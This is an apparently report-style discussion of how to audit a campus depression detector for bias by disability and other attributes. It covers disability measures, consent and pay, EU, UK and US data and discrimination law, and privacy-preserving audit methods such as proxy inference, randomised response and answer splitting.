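Auditing a depression detector by disability can be circular, because depression may be the reason a participant counts as disabled. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, depression that substantially limits someone's life can qualify as a disability. How many people with such depression are recorded as disabled depends on which questions the study asks. *Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined national survey data on people whose activities were limited by depression, anxiety or another emotional problem. The ACS-6 identified 80.3% of them as disabled, while the Washington Group questions identified only 46.1%.

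The overlap is probably growing on American campuses. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that the share of college students with disabilities rose from 11% in 2012 to 21% in 2020. GAO's *Education Could Improve Information on Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2024) attributes most of the increase since 2004 to students reporting mental health conditions or attention deficit disorder.

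Grouping all disabled students together can hide a detector's failure on some of them. Suppose 40 disabled students are depressed. For 20 of them, depression is the only disability. Their symptoms are probably more severe than average and so easier to detect, and the detector misses three. The other 20 have physical or sensory disabilities, and the detector misses ten. The miss rate for all 40 is 33%, close to the 30% for students without disabilities, even though the detector misses half of those with physical or sensory disabilities.

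An audit can also count a warning as a false positive when a clinician might consider it reasonable. For example, a student with long-term depression may be doing well on medication and score below the questionnaire's cut-off, yet still sleep badly. If the detector flags her, the audit records an error.

Functional questions don't remove the circularity, because trouble concentrating is a common symptom of depression. In Rennane and Morris's survey, difficulty remembering or concentrating was the most common problem among people whom the Washington Group questions counted as disabled but who did not identify as disabled, and 47% of them reported it. The campus project's symptom rule has the same weakness, because its list includes fatigue and poor sleep. The circularity had no visible effect on average scores there. Disabled students averaged 9.0 on a depression scale and the others 8.3,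 which was not a significant difference. But the survey included only 28 disabled students, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The best solution is to record the type of disability and define the main audit group as people who have at least one disability other than depression or anxiety. A wheelchair user with depression stays in that group, because calculating its false negative rate requires members who have depression. People whose only disability is depression go into the comparison group, with their error rates reported separately. If the study has only the Washington Group answers, the researchers can repeat the analysis without the question about concentration.

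### Which questions to combine

A workable questionnaire would start with the six Washington Group questions, unchanged. The group advises against using the word "disability" anywhere in a questionnaire because it can alter the answers, so a question on self-identification should come later, on a separate page. A useful model for that question is in *Disability prevalence, disclosure, and accommodation use in pediatric residency*, a survey of doctors training in pediatrics. The question itself gives examples such as ADHD, chronic illness and hearing, and "I don't know" is an accepted answer. Anyone who answers "yes" or "I don't know" then chooses one or more types of disability. Questions about aids and devices can follow.

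Britain's former Department for International Development (DFID) found that the six questions add only about 75 seconds per person. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the answers are often health data and a rare combination of assistive devices can identify someone.

### Why disabled people share data, or don't

Few datasets contain data from many disabled people, and researchers often cannot share the ones that exist. Kamikubo, Dwivedi and Kacorri (2021), in *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging*, found 137 datasets from disabled or older people across 35 years of research. A later review by Kamikubo and colleagues (2022), *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets*, covered 190 datasets. Their participants had a wide range of ages, but there were gaps in gender and race, and it was often unclear who had assigned the demographic labels. An audit that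 adds such a dataset may therefore cover disability better but still include few disabled people from racial minorities.

In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023) asked 13 blind people about sharing data they had just recorded. Most supported sharing it to improve technology. They worried about commercial use, the personal details attached to the recordings, and never learning what their contribution had achieved. People who volunteer for a study are probably more willing to share data than most, so the reasons they gave are more informative than how many supported sharing.

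Fear of disclosure also affects the answers researchers do get. The survey of trainee doctors lists fear of stigma or bias among the possible reasons for not having accommodations, along with missing paperwork and not needing them. A student who hides her disability from her university has good reason to hide it from a study the university runs. Researchers can reduce her risk by keeping her answers from teaching staff and the disability office, and by telling her so before she answers.

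### Is equal accuracy the right goal?

Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that researchers who test for fairness look for unequal results and try to fix the data or the algorithm, but leave alone the institutions that put disabled people at a disadvantage. They want researchers to ask about justice instead, including who holds power over whom and whether a system should exist.

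Bennett and Keyes give the example of software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Doctors under-diagnose autism in girls and in some ethnic minorities, so a model trained on existing diagnoses may under-diagnose them too. A fairness audit would recommend more varied training data, but Bennett and Keyes argue that a more accurate system would still strengthen doctors' control over who counts as autistic. They also question whether an earlier diagnosis always helps a child, given the stigma and harmful therapies that can follow.

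Bennett and Keyes's other example is software that describes surroundings to blind people. Such systems recognise household objects from poor and non-Western homes less often. Better training data could close that gap, but Bennett and Keyes warn that the same technology can be used for surveillance, and that users may come to trust it over their own judgement.

The argument also applies to campus sensing. Suppose a detector is equally accurate for disabled and other students, and the university responds to each warning by pressing the student to take leave. Disabled students may have more to lose by leaving, such as accessible housing, and comparing error rates would not reveal this difference.

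But measurement is still necessary. Bennett and Keyes rely on other researchers' accuracy measurements to show that object recognition works worse for poorer households. They also accept that applying a fairness principle is better than doing nothing. Their objection is strongest against stopping once the error rates are equal.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, shares much of their concern but wants better measurement. Lundgard separates what a principle distributes from the rule for distributing it. For example, "equal predictive accuracy" distributes accuracy, and its rule is equal shares. Debates about fairness usually concern the rule, while Lundgard questions whether accuracy is the right thing to distribute.

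Lundgard's alternative comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who objected to judging justice by people's resources because people need different amounts to do the same things. Two people with equal incomes are not equally able to get around a city if one uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Lundgard argues that accuracy resembles a resource, and that a community should help decide which capabilities a system ought to support.

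For a depression detector, the relevant capability might be the ability to get the mental health care one wants. An auditor could measure the share of depressed students in each group who received such care within a month of a warning. The detector might be equally accurate for deaf and hearing students, yet do little for deaf students if the counselling service books appointments only by telephone.

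Access to care is closer to what matters than error rates are, but it takes longer to measure and requires sensitive records about treatment. Poor access can also result from failures by either the detector or the university, so a developer would still need error rates to know which to fix. An audit should start with error rates, which are easier to collect, and a university that plans to act on the predictions should also measure access to care.

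### Consent, effort and pay

Disabled people can consent to a study only if they can use its forms. The consent form should work with a screen reader and be written in plain language, with a sign-language version where deaf participants need one. Researchers should have disabled people test the whole process, including charging the watch and answering the weekly survey. Park, Bragg and colleagues (2021) did something similar for *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities*. They combined interviews with a survey in which people uploaded example files through an online portal.

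The Washington Group advises against excluding anyone for being unable to answer alone, and allows another person to answer for them if necessary. This is reasonable for a question about walking but much less reasonable for a depression questionnaire, because a relative may not know how the participant feels. Wherever possible, a supporter should relay the participant's own answers.

The six disability questions add little to the burden on participants. The campus project's 2020 questionnaire took about an hour, and it could take much longer for someone who listens to each question or types with one finger. Researchers can let people save their answers and return later, and pay them for the time they take.

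GLOBEM's payments depended on how fully students complied with the study. This encourages complete data, but it pays less to a participant whose illness makes her miss surveys or forget to charge her phone. A fixed payment for each week of enrolment would be fairer, perhaps with a small bonus for completed surveys. Some disability benefits strictly limit income or savings, so a payment could cost a participant more than she gains. The team should warn people of this risk before they enrol, and let them take a smaller payment or spread it over several months.

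## What does the law allow?

Researchers and companies can often lawfully collect identity data for a fairness audit, but the conditions depend on the attribute and on whether the audit is academic research or part of running a product. Data protection law limits who may record an attribute and how they may use it, while discrimination law limits treating people worse because of it. The two kinds of law cover different sets of attributes.

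The table shows whether each attribute gets more protection than ordinary personal data and whether general discrimination law covers it. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the US data column describes state laws.

| Attribute | EU: data | EU: discrimination | UK: data | UK: discrimination | US: data | US: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely, though some states list transgender status | Yes |
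| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immigrant background | If it reveals ethnic origin | If it amounts to ethnic origin | If it reveals ethnic origin | Mostly, as national origin | In some states, as national origin | Yes, as national origin |
| Legal immigration status | No | Rarely | No | No | Yes, in nearly all these laws | Partly, mainly in hiring |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes, at work | Yes, as health data | Yes | Yes, as health data | Yes |
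| First-generation student status | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### Where data law and discrimination law differ

Gender is not special category data in the EU or the UK, so a researcher can record it under the rules for ordinary personal data, which still require a good reason. In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a French railway company had no need to make customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket. An auditor has a better reason to ask. Asking for sex assigned at birth as well is legally riskier, because the two answers together can reveal that someone is transgender, which may reveal information about their health. The same court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals special category data gets the same protection.

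Country of birth is not on the EU's list of special category data either, but it often reveals ethnic origin, which is. Discrimination law is narrower. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, after a Danish lender asked a customer for extra identification because he was born outside Europe's free-trade area. European researchers would be wise to treat birthplace as special category data, even though a gap between students born abroad and their classmates might not count as ethnic discrimination.

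The mismatch is most troubling for immigration status. A leak could lead to someone's deportation, yet EU and UK law treat immigration status as ordinary personal data. American state laws protect it better, but discrimination law offers little protection in any of these places. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that employers who had exploited two Nigerian women's insecure immigration status had not discriminated by race. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that refusing to hire non-citizens was not discrimination by national origin, though a later law bars some hiring discrimination by citizenship.

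First-generation students have no specific protection in any of the three. A team can ask about parents' education under the ordinary rules, and no law requires a developer to check whether a system works less well for these students. However, EU and UK law prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. If first-generation students at a university come disproportionately from one ethnic group, using a detector that works less well for them might be indirect discrimination.

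### Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A research team needs both an exception and a general legal basis, such as the public interest. A depression study needs an exception even if it never asks about race or disability, because depression scores are health data.

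The law firm Baker Botts, in *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research*, lists the exceptions open to researchers: explicit consent; EU or national law on grounds such as research, public health or substantial public interest; and data that people have clearly made public themselves. The last exception will rarely help a sensing study.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has drafted guidelines on research. According to the draft (EDPB, 2026), EU or national law can authorise research on special category data if it includes specific safeguards, and countries can add conditions for health data. German law, for example, allows research without consent when the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the participants'. If no law permits the research, the team can ask for explicit consent instead. A study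 that recruits in several countries may therefore need consent in one and not in another.

A European university may already hold its students' ethnicity in enrolment records. In a factsheet on the guidelines, the EDPB (2026) presumes that reusing such data for research is compatible with the university's original purpose for collecting them. The researchers still need a legal basis and safeguards.

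### Why consent is doubtful between unequal parties

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, and they may not feel free to refuse an organisation that has power over them. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined a municipality 200,000 kronor after one of its schools used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the regulator found it invalid because of the imbalance of power between the school and its pupils. He et al. cite similar arguments about hiring, where applicants may be unable to refuse a potential employer freely.

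A university that tests a depression detector on its own students has the same problem, particularly if students suspect that their tutors will learn who refused. It can reduce the problem by using a national research law as its exception under Article 9, so that the dataset's legality doesn't depend on proving that every student felt free to say no. The university would still ask every student's permission, which ethics boards usually require, and accept refusals.

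Companies can sometimes use the research exception too. Baker Botts notes that the EDPB's draft accepts drug companies' clinical trials as scientific research if they meet its criteria. Routine testing of a product already on sale is much less likely to qualify, so companies have a greater need for a permission written for bias testing.

### Article 10(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained such a permission. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it to use under its own name. High-risk systems include many medical devices and some systems that affect access to education, jobs and services.

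Article 10(5) let these providers process special category data when this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It drew on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, so providers did not need explicit consent. They did have to meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for a depression detector |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The provider must first consider artificial phone records or anonymous totals |
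| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and staff cannot copy ethnicity into a marketing database |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can open the file |
| No transfer to other parties, or access by them | The provider cannot pool its records with another company's |
| Deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | An audit of next year's version may need new answers |
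| A written record of why the data were strictly necessary | The provider must explain why other data could not do the job |

Whether collecting data is "strictly necessary" depends partly on statistics. If a company asks 18 disabled users about their disabilities for an audit that is almost certain to be inconclusive, it will struggle to argue that it needed the answers. Pooling data with other organisations could make the sample large enough, but the ban on transfers is an obstacle. Read literally, the ban could also prevent a company from sharing data with an independent auditor, which would work against the law's aim of exposing bias. Some privacy technologies might reduce the conflict by letting organisations compute a joint result without exchanging answers.

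The six conditions apply only to special category data. A provider that recorded its users' visa types would have to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules on security and retention, but the AI Act would not require it to delete the file once it had corrected the bias.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. The first paragraph of Article 4a covers providers of high-risk systems, as Article 10(5) did. The second extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems (organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

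The maker of a wellness app that is not high-risk can therefore use the permission, and so can a university that buys a detector. Both must be looking for a bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. If a detector misses depression more often in one ethnic group, that bias would probably qualify.

Both paragraphs keep the words "strictly necessary", although the European Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to restore the stricter standard. They supported a wider permission in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people,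 but wanted it limited to serious risks and illustrated with examples. The final text gives one example, tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

The regulators had also complained that the draft left it unclear whether developers of other systems had to test for bias. The final text clarifies that the second paragraph does not require this. The duties on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The permission already applies, so providers can prepare before then.

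Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the other direction, arguing that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". That judgement is too harsh for bias testing, because many more organisations can now use the permission, even though the conditions are as demanding as before. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission and the EDPB have also been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which will cover bias detection.

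### Academic research and banned uses under the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An academic team that builds a detector only to study it therefore has no duty under the Act to test it for bias. The team also cannot count on Article 4a to justify collecting ethnicity data, so it has to find an exception in the GDPR.

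The Act also does not apply to most testing before a system's release. This fits awkwardly with the permission to test for bias, since the best time to find bias is before release. But according to the recitals, the permission should let providers of high-risk systems detect and correct bias while they prepare to comply.

Some systems would be illegal even if their error rates were the same for every group. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the practices that the EU has banned since February 2025. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include physiological and behavioural measurements. European researchers could study a model that uses wristbands to estimate pupils' emotional engagement, but a school probably could not use it. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes,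 which may allow a depression detector.

A ban on sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race, also makes it risky to infer these characteristics from other data. If users hadn't reported their race, a company would need legal advice before guessing it from their heart-rate data.

### Changes to the GDPR that are still pending

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. The EU member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 9 applies for now. The member states' version keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). These standards could affect how researchers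 must handle participant files that use codes instead of names.

Critics object mainly to provisions on training AI. The privacy group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026), and Rudl also describes the governments' position as weakening data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a trade-union institute found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. This would be a particular concern in workplace sensing, where consent is already doubtful.

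### Equality monitoring in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's special categories after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception for equality monitoring. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation if it needs them to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. It does not need consent, but it must keep a policy document, avoid causing substantial damage or distress, and stop using a person's data within a reasonable time if they object in writing.

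This exception suits fairness audits well because both universities and companies can use it, for any type of AI system. British makers of low-risk wellness apps could therefore test for ethnic bias without consent years before the EU extended its own permission to such apps. However, the exception does not cover using the data to make decisions about particular people. An auditor could compare a detector's error rates by ethnicity, but the university could not rely on the exception to feed ethnicity data into a live detector that flags individual students.

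Britain has a separate exception for research in the public interest. A 2025 law confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research, so company studies may qualify as well as academic ones.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited recruitment software in 2024 and found tools that inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, sometimes from their names. It concluded that these guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively.

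British public bodies may also have a duty to test. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check it for racial or sex bias. Public universities have the same general equality duty, so a university that bought a depression detector would be unwise to rely on the seller's assurances. Its audit should record which concept of gender it used, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. The Act protects transgender people separately, under gender reassignment.

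### Research and privacy rules in the United States

American rules depend heavily on who collects the data. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, has no list of sensitive attributes. An ethics board decides whether a study's risks are reasonable given its benefits and whether the study adequately protects participants' confidentiality. Participants must normally give informed consent. Certificates of Confidentiality separately protect the data from legal demands.

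Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A board would consider what a leak could do to disabled participants, but it might disregard the chance that someone will later use the findings to infer strangers' disabilities from their phone records.

Some research rules require identity data. A 1993 law requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of minority groups, and the agency has research teams report participants' sex, race and ethnicity. But federal student-privacy law generally requires a student's written consent before a university gives researchers identifiable records, such as enrolment records. An exception covers some studies conducted for the university, for example to improve teaching.

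A company that tests its own product without federal money usually falls outside the Common Rule, though the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for clinical studies of medical devices. State privacy laws may apply instead. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and most of these require consent before a company processes sensitive data. These laws commonly exempt universities or research that follows the Common Rule. A university and a company could therefore face quite different rules when asking the same people about their immigration status.

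Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, could obstruct audits. It lets companies collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary to provide or maintain a product or service that the customer requested. EU law uses almost the same words to permit bias testing, but a Maryland customer who requests a sleep tracker has not requested a fairness audit. A company could argue that it cannot maintain a reliable product without testing it on people from all groups. Running the audit as a separate research study with volunteers would be safer.

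Other restrictions apply to particular sectors. Federal law bars lenders from recording race in most non-mortgage lending, but makes an exception for certain self-tests. A lender that corrects the problems it finds can also keep the results out of some legal proceedings. Neither provision has an equivalent for sensing apps. Employers may not ask job applicants whether they are disabled, and may ask employees about disability only in limited circumstances, such as a voluntary health programme. An employer auditing a workplace stress tracker by disability would do better to have an independent team survey volunteers and keep their answers from managers.

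### Federal policy on unequal results since 2025

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice has worse results for a protected group without adequate justification. Most fairness audits look for evidence of disparate impact.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. It also directs agencies to give such cases low priority. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

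The order cannot repeal laws that Congress passed. Employment law has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, so workers can still sue, and some states have their own rules. Students have fewer options because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate racial impact under the main civil rights law for federally funded programmes. That left enforcement to federal agencies. Under the order, universities face much less federal pressure to check whether their detectors miss Black students more often than others.

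The order does not prohibit collecting race for an audit. Using race as an input to a deployed model is riskier, because treating two people with identical phone logs differently by race could count as disparate treatment. An auditor who uses race only in the evaluation dataset avoids that problem.

### When a study becomes a service

Different rules can apply to the same software when its use changes. For example, a European university might collect students' ethnicity under a research law, use the data to audit a depression detector it has built, and publish the audit. If its counselling service then adopts the detector, the university becomes a provider under the AI Act because it has put its own system to use, and it can no longer rely on the Act's research exclusion.

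The university cannot assume that it may reuse the research answers to monitor the new service. The EDPB presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with their original purpose, but it does not presume the same when research data are reused for other purposes. If the detector counts as high-risk, *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the university to address where its data came from and why it first collected them. The university could ask the original participants for permission, or survey a sample of the service's users under Article 4a. A new survey would also test the detector on its actual users.

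The rules would change in a similar way if an American university licensed its detector to a start-up. The start-up's own testing would probably fall outside the Common Rule, and state privacy law could apply to its customers' answers. The study participants' consent forms would still limit what data the university could share. If the forms promised that only researchers would see the answers, the start-up would have to collect its own data.

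## Can an audit run without anyone seeing individual identities?

An auditor can compare a detector's error rates without knowing which participants are disabled. She needs only the totals for how many depressed people in each group the detector identified and how many it missed. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such totals, broken down by gender, to investigate the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. The institute had no individual records and could not run the algorithm, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025).

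Someone still has to turn individual records into totals, but several techniques limit what that person sees. Most of them suit organisations with thousands or millions of records. For a study of a few hundred people, splitting each answer between two organisations works best, because it adds no error to the results for groups that are already small.

### Guessing race from surname and address

Proxy inference avoids the question altogether. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census tables, one showing the racial makeup of each surname and the other showing where people of each race live:

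P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that one in 100,000 White Americans and six in 100,000 Black Americans live in a certain postcode area. Multiplying each group's two figures gives a ratio of 0.6 to 2.4, so a person with that surname who lives in that area has an 80% probability of being Black. The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Osoba and colleagues, who use it at LinkedIn, accept that this assumption is probably false.

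An auditor then has to use these probabilities to compare groups. The common approach assigns each person to a race if the probability passes a threshold, and drops everyone else. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can greatly exaggerate a gap between groups. In its example, 100 people of an advantaged race and 100 of a disadvantaged race apply for loans. A rich neighbourhood contains 70 of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged ones, and a poor neighbourhood contains the rest. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who guesses race from address counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

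In another of their examples, the lender slightly favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood but approves more people in the rich neighbourhood. The auditor finds a gap of 46 points, when the true gap is 10. In both cases, her mistakes about race are correlated with the outcome she is measuring.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to the advantaged group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average and 0.3 in the other group's. This method estimates the gap at exactly 40 points in the example with the larger true gap. In the other example, it estimates about 18 points, which is still too high but much closer than 46.

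Chen and colleagues tested thresholds and fractional counting on about 17 million American mortgage applications. They guessed each applicant's race from location alone, then compared the results with those based on the applicants' known race. Thresholds exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a strict threshold of 90% left 63% of applicants unclassified. Fractional counting understated the gaps, because lenders in most areas approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

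Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that many common measures of disparity are generally unidentifiable from proxies. Different true gaps can fit the same data equally well, so more data would not solve the problem.

The method is particularly unsuited to a campus study. Students in the same hall of residence share a postcode, so their addresses are little help in guessing their race. If the guesses gave every student the same probabilities, fractional counting would find no gap between racial groups, however large the real gap was.

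### Why guessing disability or immigration status is itself a harm

No census table gives the probability that someone with a given surname is disabled. An auditor would have to infer disability from something else, such as slow typing or a low step count. The auditor would then hold a possibly false record that the student could not refuse or correct.

For rare groups, most of the people a model labels as members would also be labeled wrongly. Suppose a model infers from phone data which students are undocumented, and correctly classifies 90% of undocumented students and 90% of other students. In a group of 1,000 students, 20 of them undocumented, it would label 116 as undocumented, and 98 of those labels would be false. If the list leaked, immigration officers could go to the homes of both correctly and wrongly labeled students.

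The list would be of little use to an auditor anyway. If a depression detector misses 60% of depressed undocumented students and 30% of other depressed students, its miss rate among depressed students on the list would be about 35%. The auditor would measure a gap of about 5 points instead of 30.

LinkedIn avoids some of these dangers by never assigning a member to a single race and by deleting its estimates after each audit. Osoba and colleagues also rejected a design that would have stored deliberately falsified race labels, partly because a lasting link between a person and a label is risky even when the label may be wrong. They doubt the approach would transfer easily to Europe, where the categories that matter, such as migration status, religion and Roma descent, vary between countries.

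### Randomised response

Participants may answer a sensitive question more honestly if no answer can prove anything about them. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to give them that protection. Each participant privately uses a spinner or an app to choose between two statements, "I was born abroad" and "I was not born abroad". She replies "true" or "false" without revealing which statement she got.

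If the spinner selects "I was born abroad" with probability p, and the share of participants born abroad is π, the expected share of "true" replies is:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The researcher observes λ, knows p, and solves for the share:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.75 and 24% of participants were born abroad, about the same share as in GLOBEM. The expected share of "true" replies is 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 37%, and applying the formula to 37% gives back 24%.

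The spinner adds a lot of noise. With n participants, the variance of the estimate is:

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The left-hand term is the ordinary sampling variance, 0.18/n in this example, and the spinner adds 0.75/n. The total is about five times as large as the sampling variance alone, so the researcher needs about five times as many participants for the same precision. That multiple is higher for rarer groups, as the table shows.

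| Group | True share | Sample needed, compared with direct questions | Chance that someone who replies "true" is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 24% | 5 times | 49% |
| Disabled | 9.1% | 10 times | 23% |
| Undocumented | 2% | 39 times | 6% |

The last column shows how well the method protects people. A "true" reply raises the probability that a participant was born abroad from 24% to 49%, but she can still plausibly deny that she was.

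A fairness audit needs to measure how many of a group's members the detector missed, as well as the group's share. The auditor can estimate this by applying the formula separately to the depressed people the detector missed and those it caught. But in a study with 80 depressed participants, about 19 of them born abroad, the spinner alone gives the estimate of the number born abroad a standard deviation of nearly eight people. Separate estimates for missed and caught cases would be too imprecise to be worth reporting.

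Participants also have to follow the instructions. An undocumented student who doesn't trust the spinner may give whichever reply sounds safer, which biases the estimate. With a few hundred people, randomised response is a reasonable way to estimate how common a status is, but a poor way to audit a detector. Its great advantage is that participants protect their own answers before anyone else receives them.

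### Splitting each answer between two organisations

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. In a simple version described by He and colleagues, a participant's answer, x, is 1 for disabled and 0 for not disabled. Software picks a random number r, then sends x + r to one organisation and x − r to another. If x is 1 and r is 14, a university might receive 15 and a disability charity −13. Adding the two numbers and halving the sum recovers the answer, but neither organisation can do this alone.

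The organisations can each add up their own numbers and exchange only the sums, so they never need to recover anyone's answer. The table shows five invented students, all of whom are depressed.

| Student | Disabled (x) | Random number (r) | University holds (x + r) | Charity holds (x − r) | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | 15 | −13 | Missed |
| B | 0 | 52 | 52 | −52 | Missed |
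| C | 1 | −8 | −7 | 9 | Caught |
| D | 0 | 31 | 31 | −31 | Caught |
| E | 1 | 20 | 21 | −19 | Missed |

The university's numbers add up to 112 and the charity's to −106. The sum of these totals is 6, and half of that is 3, the number of disabled students. The two organisations then repeat the calculation for the students whom the detector missed. The totals are 88 and −84, which add up to 4, and half of that is 2, so the detector missed two disabled students. Its false negative rate is two out of three, or 67%, for disabled students and one out of two, or 50%, for the other students.

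If y is 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise, a group's average is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x. In this example, both organisations have to know which coded records the detector missed. More elaborate protocols keep this secret too, by multiplying split or encrypted values.

Real systems also should not draw r from between 0 and 100, because a university that received 101 would know that x was 1. Software therefore usually uses numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that every possible share is equally likely whatever the answer.

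In the version that He and colleagues describe, a trusted outside organisation receives the answer and could see it before splitting it. A sensing study can avoid this because its participants already have an app on their phones. The app could split the answer and send each part directly to its holder.

This method suits small studies because its result is exact, so an audit needs no more participants than it would with ordinary data. Several universities could also use it to pool data from their few disabled participants without showing one another the answers. But results for a small group would be no more informative than they would be with ordinary data.

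### What people wanted from such a scheme

In a survey about schemes of this kind, He and colleagues questioned 833 European job seekers and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants had to answer three questions about the technique correctly before they could continue. They then ranked seven features of a scheme by importance and made five simulated choices, each between two complete schemes with the option of rejecting both.

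| Feature | Weight in the direct ranking | Weight in the simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| How the scheme protects privacy | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| What information it collects | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| What kind of fairness it serves | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

Privacy protection came first in the ranking, but payment mattered most in the simulated choices, even though the largest reward was a $5 gift card. Where the data would be stored came second in those choices, at 20.3%, just ahead of the fairness goal. This suggests that people still cared about risk when it was concrete. People can judge whether to trust a research centre more easily than whether to trust an encryption method.

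Participants also rated individual options, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%. Anonymisation and encryption scored 76%, or 86% with split storage added. As holders of the data, research centres scored 77%, non-profit organisations 73% and specialised companies 57%. A university planning an audit could therefore reasonably choose another research centre or a non-profit as its partner.

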